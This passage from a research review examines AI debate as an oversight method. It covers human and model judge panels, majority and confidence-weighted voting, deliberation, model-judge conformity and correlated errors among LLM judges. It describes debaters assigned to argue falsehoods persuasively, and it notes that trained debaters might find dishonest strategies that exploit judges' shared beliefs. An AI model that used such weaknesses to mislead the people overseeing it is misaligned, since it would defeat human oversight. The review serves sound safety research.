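Carro and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions before the debate, unlike those in the story experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, on ten topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three rounds of at most 100 words per turn. The researchers recruited 507 non-expert participants online, each of whom took part only once.

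One true claim was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the government had only funded early research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. The debater for the false claim had to build its whole case on a broader falsehood, that nobody has developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate it argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

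Before the debate, participants chose whether they believed the broad truth or the broad falsehood, and the researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants also gave a first verdict on the specific claim, and this verdict matched their broad belief about two thirds of the time. They then read the debate and gave a second verdict.

| Who gave the verdict | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
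|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges, consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Single judges, debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote (72 panels of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same panels) | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion groups, each person counted separately (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Debate clearly helped single judges. Of the 92, 19 switched from the false claim to the true one and only 4 went the other way. But their accuracy after the debate was 57.6% (53 of 92), which isn't reliably better than chance. The improvement looks large partly because they started well below chance, as the researchers had written the false claims to sound plausible. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different claim on the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right, which isn't reliably above chance either. Consultancy raised people's average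 confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

People with a mistaken broad belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with a correct one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found the opposite for COVID-19: debate raised accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among skeptics. One likely reason is that few people care much about the history of supersonic flight, whereas many skeptics had held their views on COVID-19 for years. People are more likely to keep such long-held beliefs after a debate, and so to vote according to them on a panel.

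### Whether the vote beat a single judge

Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels in this experiment after the fact, by combining the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate. These people came from three of their experiments: one with debate alone, one with discussion among people, and one in which a person talked with two AI models. The panels used only the verdicts people gave straight after the debate, before any discussion, so no panel member could influence another.

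Both kinds of vote did significantly better after the debate than before it (p = .028 in each case), so reading a debate improves a panel's verdict. The researchers report no test of whether a panel does better than one judge.

The 57.6% for single judges comes from only one of the three experiments that supplied the votes. Across all three, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate, and the reported figure for a pooled sample of debate and discussion participants is 61.3%. Compared with these two figures, majority voting, at 62.5%, is roughly one to four points better than a single judge, and confidence-weighted voting is roughly four to seven points better. With 72 panels, the margin of error on each voting figure is about eleven points in either direction, so there may be no real gain.

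A small gain is also to be expected. If three judges err independently and each is right 58.6% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives their majority an accuracy of 62.8%, almost exactly the figure the researchers found. Detecting an improvement that small with any confidence would take a thousand panels or more. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between voting that works as the formula predicts and voting that has no effect.

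The advantage of weighting by confidence is even less certain, at 47 correct panels instead of 45. Unlike in the story experiment, weighting could overturn a two-to-one majority here, because people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and two hesitant judges could count for less than one sure judge. Confidence did carry some information, since verdicts rated at least 75 were right 74% of the time. But about one in four of them was still wrong, compared with about one in seventeen in the story debates.

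Panels were more accurate when most of their members had started with the correct broad belief. The half of the 72 panels with such a majority were right 83.3% of the time after the debate, while the half in which most members had started with the mistaken belief were right 41.7% of the time. Across the same three experiments, single judges with the correct belief were right 70.2% of the time and those with the mistaken belief 44.1%.

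So voting seems to have helped when most of the panel began with the right idea, and to have done nothing or slight harm when most began with the wrong one. The theory of misleading debates predicts this pattern. Each half contains only 36 panels, and the differences from single judges could be due to chance. Even so, panels that began with a mistaken majority chose the lie 58% of the time, a poor result for three people who had just read a full rebuttal of it.

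### Why the two experiments differ so much

A panel of six was right up to 98% of the time in one experiment, and a panel of three was right about 65% of the time in the other. Panel size explains little of this gap, since the accuracy of single judges already differed by about 30 points between the experiments. Voting then widened the gap, because it helps good judges more than mediocre ones. If three independent judges are each right 88% of the time, voting cuts their error rate from 12% to 4%, but if each is right 58.6% of the time, it removes only about a tenth of their errors.

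Single judges' results probably differed mainly because of the evidence available to them. In the story debates, judges could trust the quotations, and the honest debater could often settle the matter with the right one. Khan and colleagues warn that without trustworthy quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the false answer is correct. The debates on science and technology had no such check. When one debater cited the Concorde and the other denied that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, a reader who had never heard of the Concorde could rely only on what the debaters said.

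Carro and colleagues suggest another reason, that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks and less when it has to change the judge's mind. The judges also differed. The 21 people in the story experiment had passed a selection process, practiced for weeks and judged dozens of debates, while the online participants saw one debate each. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

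Selecting judges who agree with one another could also have affected the story panels, though the direction is unclear. They may agree because they are careful readers, in which case selection removes individual errors before the vote. They may also agree because they read stories in the same way, so the panel would share more errors.

### Why discussion did not help

In the discussion experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then met in an online chat. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Each participant then gave a final verdict, which did not have to match the others'. Six people switched from the false claim to the true one and seven switched the other way, so accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 66% to 71% even though accuracy did not improve, so confidence ratings meant for weighting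 votes are better collected before the judges talk.

This is surprising given the results that Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. The "debates" in the title are group discussions, without AI or assigned sides. The researchers asked 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again.

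The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Individuals' revised estimates also had 31% less error. A second attempt at questions the groups had not discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so the benefit came from talking. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students reported mostly sharing arguments and reasoning together, and to a lesser extent averaging their numbers.

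Much of the benefit came from combining groups that had not talked to each other. The answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of the same number of people's first estimates. Discussion made estimates more similar within groups but more different between groups, so errors canceled out when Navajas and colleagues averaged across groups. Revised estimates from people in different groups had 26% less error than the same number from people in the same group. Carro and colleagues counted each person's final verdict separately and did not combine verdicts across chat rooms, so they could not have seen this effect.

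That can't be the whole explanation, because individuals improved in Buenos Aires and didn't in the chat rooms. The type of question probably matters. Five people guessing the height of a tower can settle on a number that none of them first thought of, and high guesses offset low ones. Two rival claims leave no room for a compromise answer. The participants in Buenos Aires also knew different things, such as how many floors a tower might have, while debate judges have all just read the same few hundred words and so have less to tell each other. Finally, nobody in Buenos Aires had tried to mislead the group before it began to talk.

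The null result is also imprecise, because an experiment with 127 people in small groups could easily have missed a real effect of several points in either direction. A fairer test of the idea from Buenos Aires would have several separate groups discuss the same AI debate, then take a vote among the groups.

### How far the human results reach

The case for pooling human verdicts is good when individual judges are already reliable and can check the evidence, but much weaker when they are untrained and may hold a mistaken belief. For untrained judges, debate itself produced most of the improvement, and the added gain from voting was too small to distinguish from chance.

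The debaters in both experiments had little freedom to look for the panel's weak points. The researchers assigned both sides in advance, so a dishonest debater could not choose the falsehood its judges were most likely to believe. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore concern average performance, not the worst case.

The debaters had not trained against human panels either. In the story experiment, a copy of the model stood in for a model judge and chose the most persuasive of sixteen drafts. People and models do not find the same things persuasive. When Khan and colleagues tried two weaker debaters that model judges had rated very differently, human judges were about equally accurate with both. Human judges were also less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, so up to that level, more skilled debaters had led them to the right answer more often. Michael and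 colleagues caution that there might be a dishonest strategy their human debaters never discovered, and training is a good way to discover one.

The panels, with three members in one experiment and at most eight in the other, were also too small to show whether larger panels would lose accuracy, as in the earlier example with misleading debates. A better experiment would have more people judge each transcript and use several transcripts per question. Researchers would need both to separate judges' mistakes from debaters' mistakes and to count how often two people who read the same lie both believe it.

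## Experiments that pool model verdicts on AI debates

Model judges can give thousands of verdicts at little cost, so researchers can have many of them judge the same transcript, which was rarely possible in the human experiments. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven model judges, using the same claims about science and technology and the same debater model as in their human experiments. Reading a debate did not make any of the voting panels significantly more accurate, and seven judges did no better than three. When the judges conferred, those in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, whether or not it was right.

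These results are weaker evidence against voting than they seem, because in half of the panels the researchers had instructed most of the judges to start with a mistaken belief.

### Panels with assigned beliefs

Models had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true claim 85.3% of the time before reading a debate and 78.9% of the time afterward, a decline that could be due to chance. Because this left few initial mistakes for the debate to correct, the researchers assigned each judge a correct or a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They prompted judges to answer from this perspective and ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions are in tension.

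The assigned beliefs largely determined the verdicts. Single Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned the correct belief were right 91.4% of the time before the debate and 93.4% after it. For those assigned the mistaken belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

In each panel of three, two judges held one belief and the third held the other, and each panel of seven was split four to three. For every debate, the researchers formed one panel with a correct majority and one with a mistaken majority, and the two panels differed only in one judge's belief. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge on a diverse panel also had a persona with a randomly chosen gender, race, religion, political affiliation and disability status.

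| Panel and procedure | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Uniform, 3 judges, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Uniform, 7 judges, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Uniform, 7 judges, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Uniform, 3 judges, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
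| Uniform, 3 judges, no duty to agree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Uniform, 7 judges, no duty to agree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Diverse, 3 judges, no duty to agree | 59.8% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Diverse, 7 judges, no duty to agree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for voting and forced consensus give the accuracy of the panel's collective answer. The rows where judges did not have to agree count each judge separately. The researchers corrected all p-values from this experiment for multiple tests.

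### Why voting changed so little

With three judges, the accuracy of majority voting rose by 3.3 points after the debate, and that of confidence-weighted voting rose by 2.8. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 1.0). The whole gain in majority voting came from panels with a correct majority, which improved from 88.9% to 95.5%. Panels with a mistaken majority were right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate.

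The average near 50% follows from the design. If every judge voted for its assigned belief, only the panels with a correct majority would be right, which is half of them at any panel size. Panels could do much better than that only if the debate persuaded judges to give up the mistaken belief. The experiment therefore tests whether a debate can overturn a mistaken majority, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it seldom did.

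The design also removes the usual advantage of a larger panel. The majority always had one more judge than the minority, so its share of the votes fell from two thirds on a panel of three to four sevenths on a panel of seven.

A uniform panel also had less variety than its size suggests. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output. In the voting experiments, judges with the same belief received the same prompt, so they probably gave the same verdict nearly every time. If two of three judges shared a belief, the vote would then be little more than counting one judge's verdict twice and the other's once.

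A rough calculation supports this. On seven-judge panels with a mistaken majority, the true answer would have won about 35% of the time before the debate and 24% after it if the judges had erred independently, at the rates measured for single judges. The actual figures were 16.7% and 20.7%.

An experiment testing whether many ordinary judges beat one would have to leave out the assigned beliefs. Without them, the five models' accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among all five would be right about 99% of the time. Carro and colleagues did not test this vote or voting on any other diverse panel. How close a real panel would come to 99% depends on how often the models are wrong about the same debates.

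The choice of Claude Sonnet 4 for the uniform panels also matters, because models responded differently to debate. Debate raised the accuracy of single judges with the mistaken belief from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. A panel of Gemini copies might have escaped a wrong majority more often.

### What confidence added

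After the debate, confidence-weighted voting by seven judges has the highest accuracy of any vote in the table, at 62.1%. Its accuracy before the debate was 63.1%, so the debate did not improve it.

The starting point is higher because a confident minority can outweigh the majority more easily on a panel of seven than on a panel of three. A lone dissenter on a panel of three needs more than twice the weight of each opponent to win, while three dissenters on a panel of seven each need just over a third more. Judges with the correct belief also tended to state higher confidence, perhaps because the belief matched what the model had learned in training. As a result, weighted panels with a mistaken majority before the debate chose the true answer 44.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% under a simple majority vote. However, weighting lowered the accuracy of panels with a correct majority from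 88.4% to 81.8%.

This advantage might disappear on questions that the judges know nothing about. Across the multi-judge experiments, judges were 10.0 points more confident when their answer fitted their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Judges with the mistaken belief were even less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Weighting verdicts by confidence would therefore favor a lie that fits a common belief.

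### An AI jury on policy debates

Judges without assigned beliefs can still share a bias. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy motions, with six AI judges deciding each of the 60 debates. The study was mainly about the debaters' overconfidence, and Prasad and Nguyen had hoped that a jury would dilute the biases of individual models.

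The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. Some also gave different verdicts when they saw the same debate again. Prasad and Nguyen considered the jury too unreliable to support their main findings and set its verdicts aside.

However, the jury's results do not show that its verdicts were random. Six judges tossing coins would agree unanimously in about 3% of debates. The side opposing the motion also won 71.7% of the debates, although the researchers had tried to give both sides a fair chance. The judges may have shared a bias that voting did not remove, or the motions may have been easier to oppose. Policy motions have no agreed true answer, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations or measure a falsehood win rate.

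### What happened when the judges conferred

In the deliberation experiments by Carro and colleagues, each judge read the debate and gave a verdict. The judges then exchanged their main points, replied to one another and decided again. Some panels had to agree on one final answer, while on others each judge gave a separate final verdict.

Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a significant decline (p = .022). The decline came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Accuracy stayed at about 8% for panels with a mistaken majority.

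But the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened 4.1% of the time. The share of panels favoring the false answer hardly changed, from 51.0% by majority before deliberation to about 51.9% by consensus afterward. Panels that reached no verdict account for most of the net loss in accuracy. In training, an undecided panel does less harm than one that rewards a false answer. Still, forcing consensus did not help here, and it took more computation than a vote.

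When judges did not have to agree, deliberation barely changed the accuracy of uniform panels of three, which ended at 50.0%. Accuracy in uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance (p = .13). Accuracy changed more within each belief group than these averages show. In uniform panels of three, the debate first pushed judges toward their assigned beliefs, raising accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among those with the correct belief and lowering it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the mistaken one. Deliberation then brought the two groups closer together, to 84.7% and 15.3%.

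### Which judges gave way

Judges in the minority were more likely to switch than judges in the majority. In uniform panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges and 8.2% of majority judges changed their answers. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Everyone on a split panel heard an objection, so the difference suggests that the number of judges on each side mattered as well as the arguments.

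This conformity makes judges more accurate when the majority is correct and less accurate when it is mistaken. In uniform panels of three that were not required to agree, judges' accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.7% on panels with a correct majority and fell from 34.2% to 31.3% on panels with a mistaken one. With equal numbers of both kinds of panel, the effects nearly cancel out. If most panels started with a correct majority, as one would hope in practice, conformity could raise average accuracy. But it would also make panels with a mistaken majority look more united, so agreement after a discussion would be poor evidence that the answer was true.

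Carro and colleagues then compared minority judges who held the correct belief with those who held the mistaken one. In uniform panels, correct minority judges were more likely to abandon the true answer than mistaken ones were to adopt it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

| Comparison | Share who switched | Statistically secure? |
|---|---|---|
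| Minority against majority judges, no duty to agree | 25.1% against 8.2% | Yes (p < .001) |
| Minority against majority judges, forced consensus | 53.8% against 5.1% | Yes (p < .001) |
| Correct against mistaken minority judges, uniform panels of 3 | 25.8% against 17.7% | No (p = .22 with confidence taken into account) |
| Correct against mistaken minority judges, uniform panels of 7 | 16.5% against 8.6% | No separate test reported |
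| Correct against mistaken minority judges, diverse panels of 3 | 18.7% against 25.8% | No reliable difference from uniform panels (p = .21) |
| Correct against mistaken minority judges, diverse panels of 7 | 11.1% against 27.8% | Reliably different from uniform panels (p < .001) |

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that model judges conform, and that diversity changes which side gains from a discussion among seven judges. It gives much weaker evidence that falsehoods persuade uniform panels more than truths do. Carro and colleagues suggest that their result could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a more modest explanation, that judges may have committed more firmly to the mistaken belief even though both groups received the same kind of instructions.

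Minority judges also switched less often on uniform panels of seven than on panels of three, perhaps because they had two allies instead of none. Research on other tasks suggests that allies don't always reduce conformity. According to the review of earlier work in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), even a few correct peers reduce conformity on visual tasks, and an even split nearly eliminates it, but on multiple-choice questions a single correct ally makes most models conform more. The review also reports that models remain vulnerable to group pressure on questions at the edge of their competence, which debate judges will often face.

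### What diversity can and cannot explain

Only diverse panels of seven gained significantly from deliberation, rising from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). Their change was 8.9 points better than that of uniform panels of seven (p < .001). Diverse panels of three rose by 3.6 points, which was not significant (p = .10).

About half of the six-point gain restored accuracy the judges had lost during the debate, since they had been right 61.3% of the time before reading it. Accuracy also rose more on panels with a correct majority (from 63.2% to 71.7%) than on those with a mistaken majority (from 53.3% to 56.9%).

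The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The personas may have mattered, though. When the five models judged alone with assigned beliefs but no personas, their accuracy before the debate averaged about 52%. Mixing models should leave that average unchanged, yet judges on diverse panels started at 60% to 61%, possibly because the personas made them follow the mistaken belief less closely. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, model judges with personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues note that these model judges also did better than models without personas.

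If the personas did loosen the assigned beliefs, they might also explain why the truth spread more easily in diverse panels. A judge with the mistaken belief may have learned the right answer in training and needed only a reminder from another judge. Such a reminder would not help on a question whose answer none of the models had learned. A better test would use hidden stories, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and vary models and personas separately.

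Researchers can also easily vary the order in which judges see the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first but only 42.4% when it came second. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 67.7% and 27.3%. If every judge on such a panel reads the arguments in the same order, they all share a bias toward the first speaker. Giving half the judges the opposite order would split their votes and expose the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so order explains little about the uniform panels.

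### Voting and consensus without debaters

Studies in which models answer ordinary questions together have found mixed results from requiring them to agree. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona, discuss a question and settle on an answer. They compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required different levels of agreement. With the smaller of two Llama models, voting did 13.2 points better than consensus on reasoning tasks but 2.8 points worse on tests of knowledge.

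Much of voting's advantage came from a set of long murder mysteries, where it led by 26.4 points. The small model often failed to follow the instructions for these mysteries under consensus, and the large gap disappeared with a bigger model. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, which require several steps of reasoning, are closer to a debate judge's choice between two answers. Voting scored 58.6% on them and consensus scored 58.4%.

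Voting in this study also came after three rounds of discussion, so it did not pool independent verdicts. The experiments on how much the models should talk are more useful for designing a panel. On StrategyQA, adding models raised accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower it. Accuracy rose by about three points when every model had to draft an answer before seeing the others' answers, and by 7.4 points when the models could see one another's previous answers but not converse. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy was generally higher when the answers were more varied. Judges on a debate panel should therefore at least commit to a verdict before they confer, as they did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

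Kaushal and Singh (2026) report a more negative result in *DeliberationBench*. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the simplest procedure, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. In the alternatives, GPT-4o-mini ranked or scored the drafts, or models defended them in a debate before GPT-4o chose. The simplest procedure won on 82.5% of questions, while debate, the best of the alternatives, won on 13.8%.

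The gap is striking, but GPT-4o also decided which procedure had won. It had already chosen the simple procedure's answer as the best of five, so the result partly measures whether GPT-4o agrees with itself. A second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same verdict 68.4% of the time. None of the procedures pooled several judges' votes, so the study isn't evidence that panels fail, though it is a reason to compare any panel with one strong judge.

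### How easily one model sways another

Conformity may not require a majority. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired seven open models on three tasks: detecting sarcasm, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's answer and a short explanation, then asked it to decide again. They scored influence from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change to the other answer). Most pairs of the larger models scored above 0.5.

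Models that answered consistently could still be swayed by another model. Gemma-27B gave the same answer ten times out of ten on 99.95% of the sarcasm items, but its average influence score as the listener on that task was 0.89. This matters for confidence-weighted panels, because a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still drop it after one objection. Influence depended more on which model was listening than on which one was arguing.

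Mixing models didn't consistently make them steadier. On the sarcasm task, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model scored 0.67 when paired with a copy of itself and only 0.14 on average when paired with other models. Llama-70B was more easily swayed by other models than by its own copies on all three tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because copies of one model can disagree only on items where that model's answers vary, while different models can disagree even when each is consistent. Even so, mixed pairs ended up more accurate than pairs of copies, as the results for diverse panels in the debate experiment would suggest.

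Qwen-72B normally saw its own earlier answer and explanation next to those of Llama-70B, and its influence score on sarcasm was 0.13. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen-72B's earlier answer from the prompt, its score rose to 0.76. Llama-70B's score stayed at 0.53 in the same test. Showing each judge its first verdict and reasons again before the final vote may be a simple safeguard for some models, though it would also help a mistaken judge resist correction.

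Models conform more to larger groups, up to a point. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people heard others give a wrong answer before giving their own. Across six models, the average shift toward the group's answer grew as the number of other participants rose from one to five, but changed by less than three percentage points between five and ten. A deliberating panel of six may therefore already create much of the pressure to conform, and a smaller panel would create less.

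## How often model judges make the same mistakes

Carro and colleagues assigned starting beliefs to most of their model judges, so their voting experiments can't show how often ordinary model judges are wrong about the same debates. Other researchers have measured shared errors on simpler tasks, in which models answer questions or grade answers without a debate. In the most detailed of these studies, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by Guneet Kohli of Apple, nine leading models from seven developers made many of the same mistakes, and their majority vote was no better than the best model alone.

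### Nine models on a thousand questions

Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

The models were right 67.5% of the time on average. The error correlation between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. A check that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. Most of this came from the first few judges, as panels of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited panel would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

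All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B.

The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Their unanimous verdicts were still wrong about one time in eleven, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of this quality would have been wrong about one time in five thousand.

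Choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their error correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

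### What independent judges would have achieved

To estimate how much this overlap lowers the panel's accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual abilities but made their errors independently. The simulation uses three tables for each model, one each for easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. Each table shows how often the model gave each label when a particular label was correct, which captures tendencies such as mistaking "neither" for "contradiction". For every item, the simulation draws each model's vote at random from the matching table, takes the majority, and repeats this 10,000 times.

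The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Kohli repeated the comparison on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where models pick the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
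| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The simulated judges have the same accuracy and habits as the real judges, so neither accuracy nor habits can explain the gap. How difficult people find the items explains only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels of difficulty, or 13.5% with ten. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any other link between models, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

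However, some items may be easy for people and misleading for nearly every model. The simulation spreads the errors on such items across all items of the same human difficulty, so the votes look easier to correct than they are. Most of the 22-point gap could come from such items, which would have the same effect as the misleading debates in the earlier model.

### Whose errors count as errors

People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence datasets, about twice the figure for the nine models. The data show only how many people chose each label, so Kohli couldn't track individual annotators across items. Kohli instead simulated groups of ten by drawing at random from those totals, which assumes that annotators are interchangeable.

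This comparison favors people because their most common label defines the correct answer. If most annotators share a misconception, they count as right, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. On factual debates, where the truth doesn't depend on what most people think, human judges could share many more errors than you would expect from these figures.

Some of the models' "errors" were also reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which humans disagreed most. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of annotators chose the same "wrong" label as the panel.

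Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still had only 2.67 effective votes. They had even fewer on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed right answer. The models also shared a tendency to label items "contradiction" when people didn't. This accounted for about half of the 51 unanimous failures, though "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

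### Stronger models and larger panels

Using more judges and newer models did not make errors less correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten developers, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, on the same three sentence datasets. The panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than the panel of nine older models on every dataset. These figures imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the panel of nine.

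The two panels differ in too many ways to prove that newer models share more errors, but a much larger study points in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance).

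More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. According to the regression for the first leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Sharing a developer adds only about two percentage points. Stronger models may have stopped making most of the errors specific to one model, while still making the errors common to all models. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

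This measure doesn't carry over directly to debate. Judges have only one false answer to choose, so two who are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same debate. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated the less accurate ones, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A debater defending a popular misconception might benefit in the same way.

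Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap is expected, because when only one or two models fail a question, the most popular wrong option automatically gets a large share of the wrong answers. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair because they were about a document the models hadn't received or a ruling more recent than their training data.

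A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, well below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence that a better voting rule could recover more correct answers, although Manrique and colleagues conclude from it that the models collectively had the knowledge to answer and that voting failed to recover it.

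### Why some panels still win

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere, is the best-known evidence for panels. It compared the majority vote of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with the verdicts of GPT-4, then the usual judge. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, and cost less than a seventh as much. On the first dataset, the panel's Cohen's kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

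GPT-4 was an unusually weak baseline on this task. It seems to have brought in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers, and an instruction not to overthink raised its score on the first dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. Comparing the panel with its own members is a fairer test of voting.

The table shows that comparison for several studies, including *SLMJury*, in which small models graded solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems, also with a reference answer. The averages are calculated from the members' individual scores.

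| Task and panel | Panel | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI sentence pairs, nine models (Kohli) | 72.0% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| Colombian law, 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | 84.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Grading solutions, best panel of three (*SLMJury*) | 89.61% | 89.27% | 89.55% |
| Natural Questions, three models (Verga and colleagues) | 0.763 | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA, same three models | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.902 |
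| HotpotQA, same three models | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.873 |

Every panel did better than its average member, but only some did better than their best member. Kohli says the apparent conflict with Verga and colleagues arises because they compared their panel with the average judge. This is only partly right, because their panel also narrowly beat its best member on two of the three datasets. It also beat its best member at matching human voters' ranking of chatbots.

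The gain in *SLMJury* is too small to count as a success for voting. The best panel beat the best judge by 0.06 points, which is less than the margin of error, and the researchers picked that panel from ten after seeing the results. Three judges with 89% accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 97% by majority vote.

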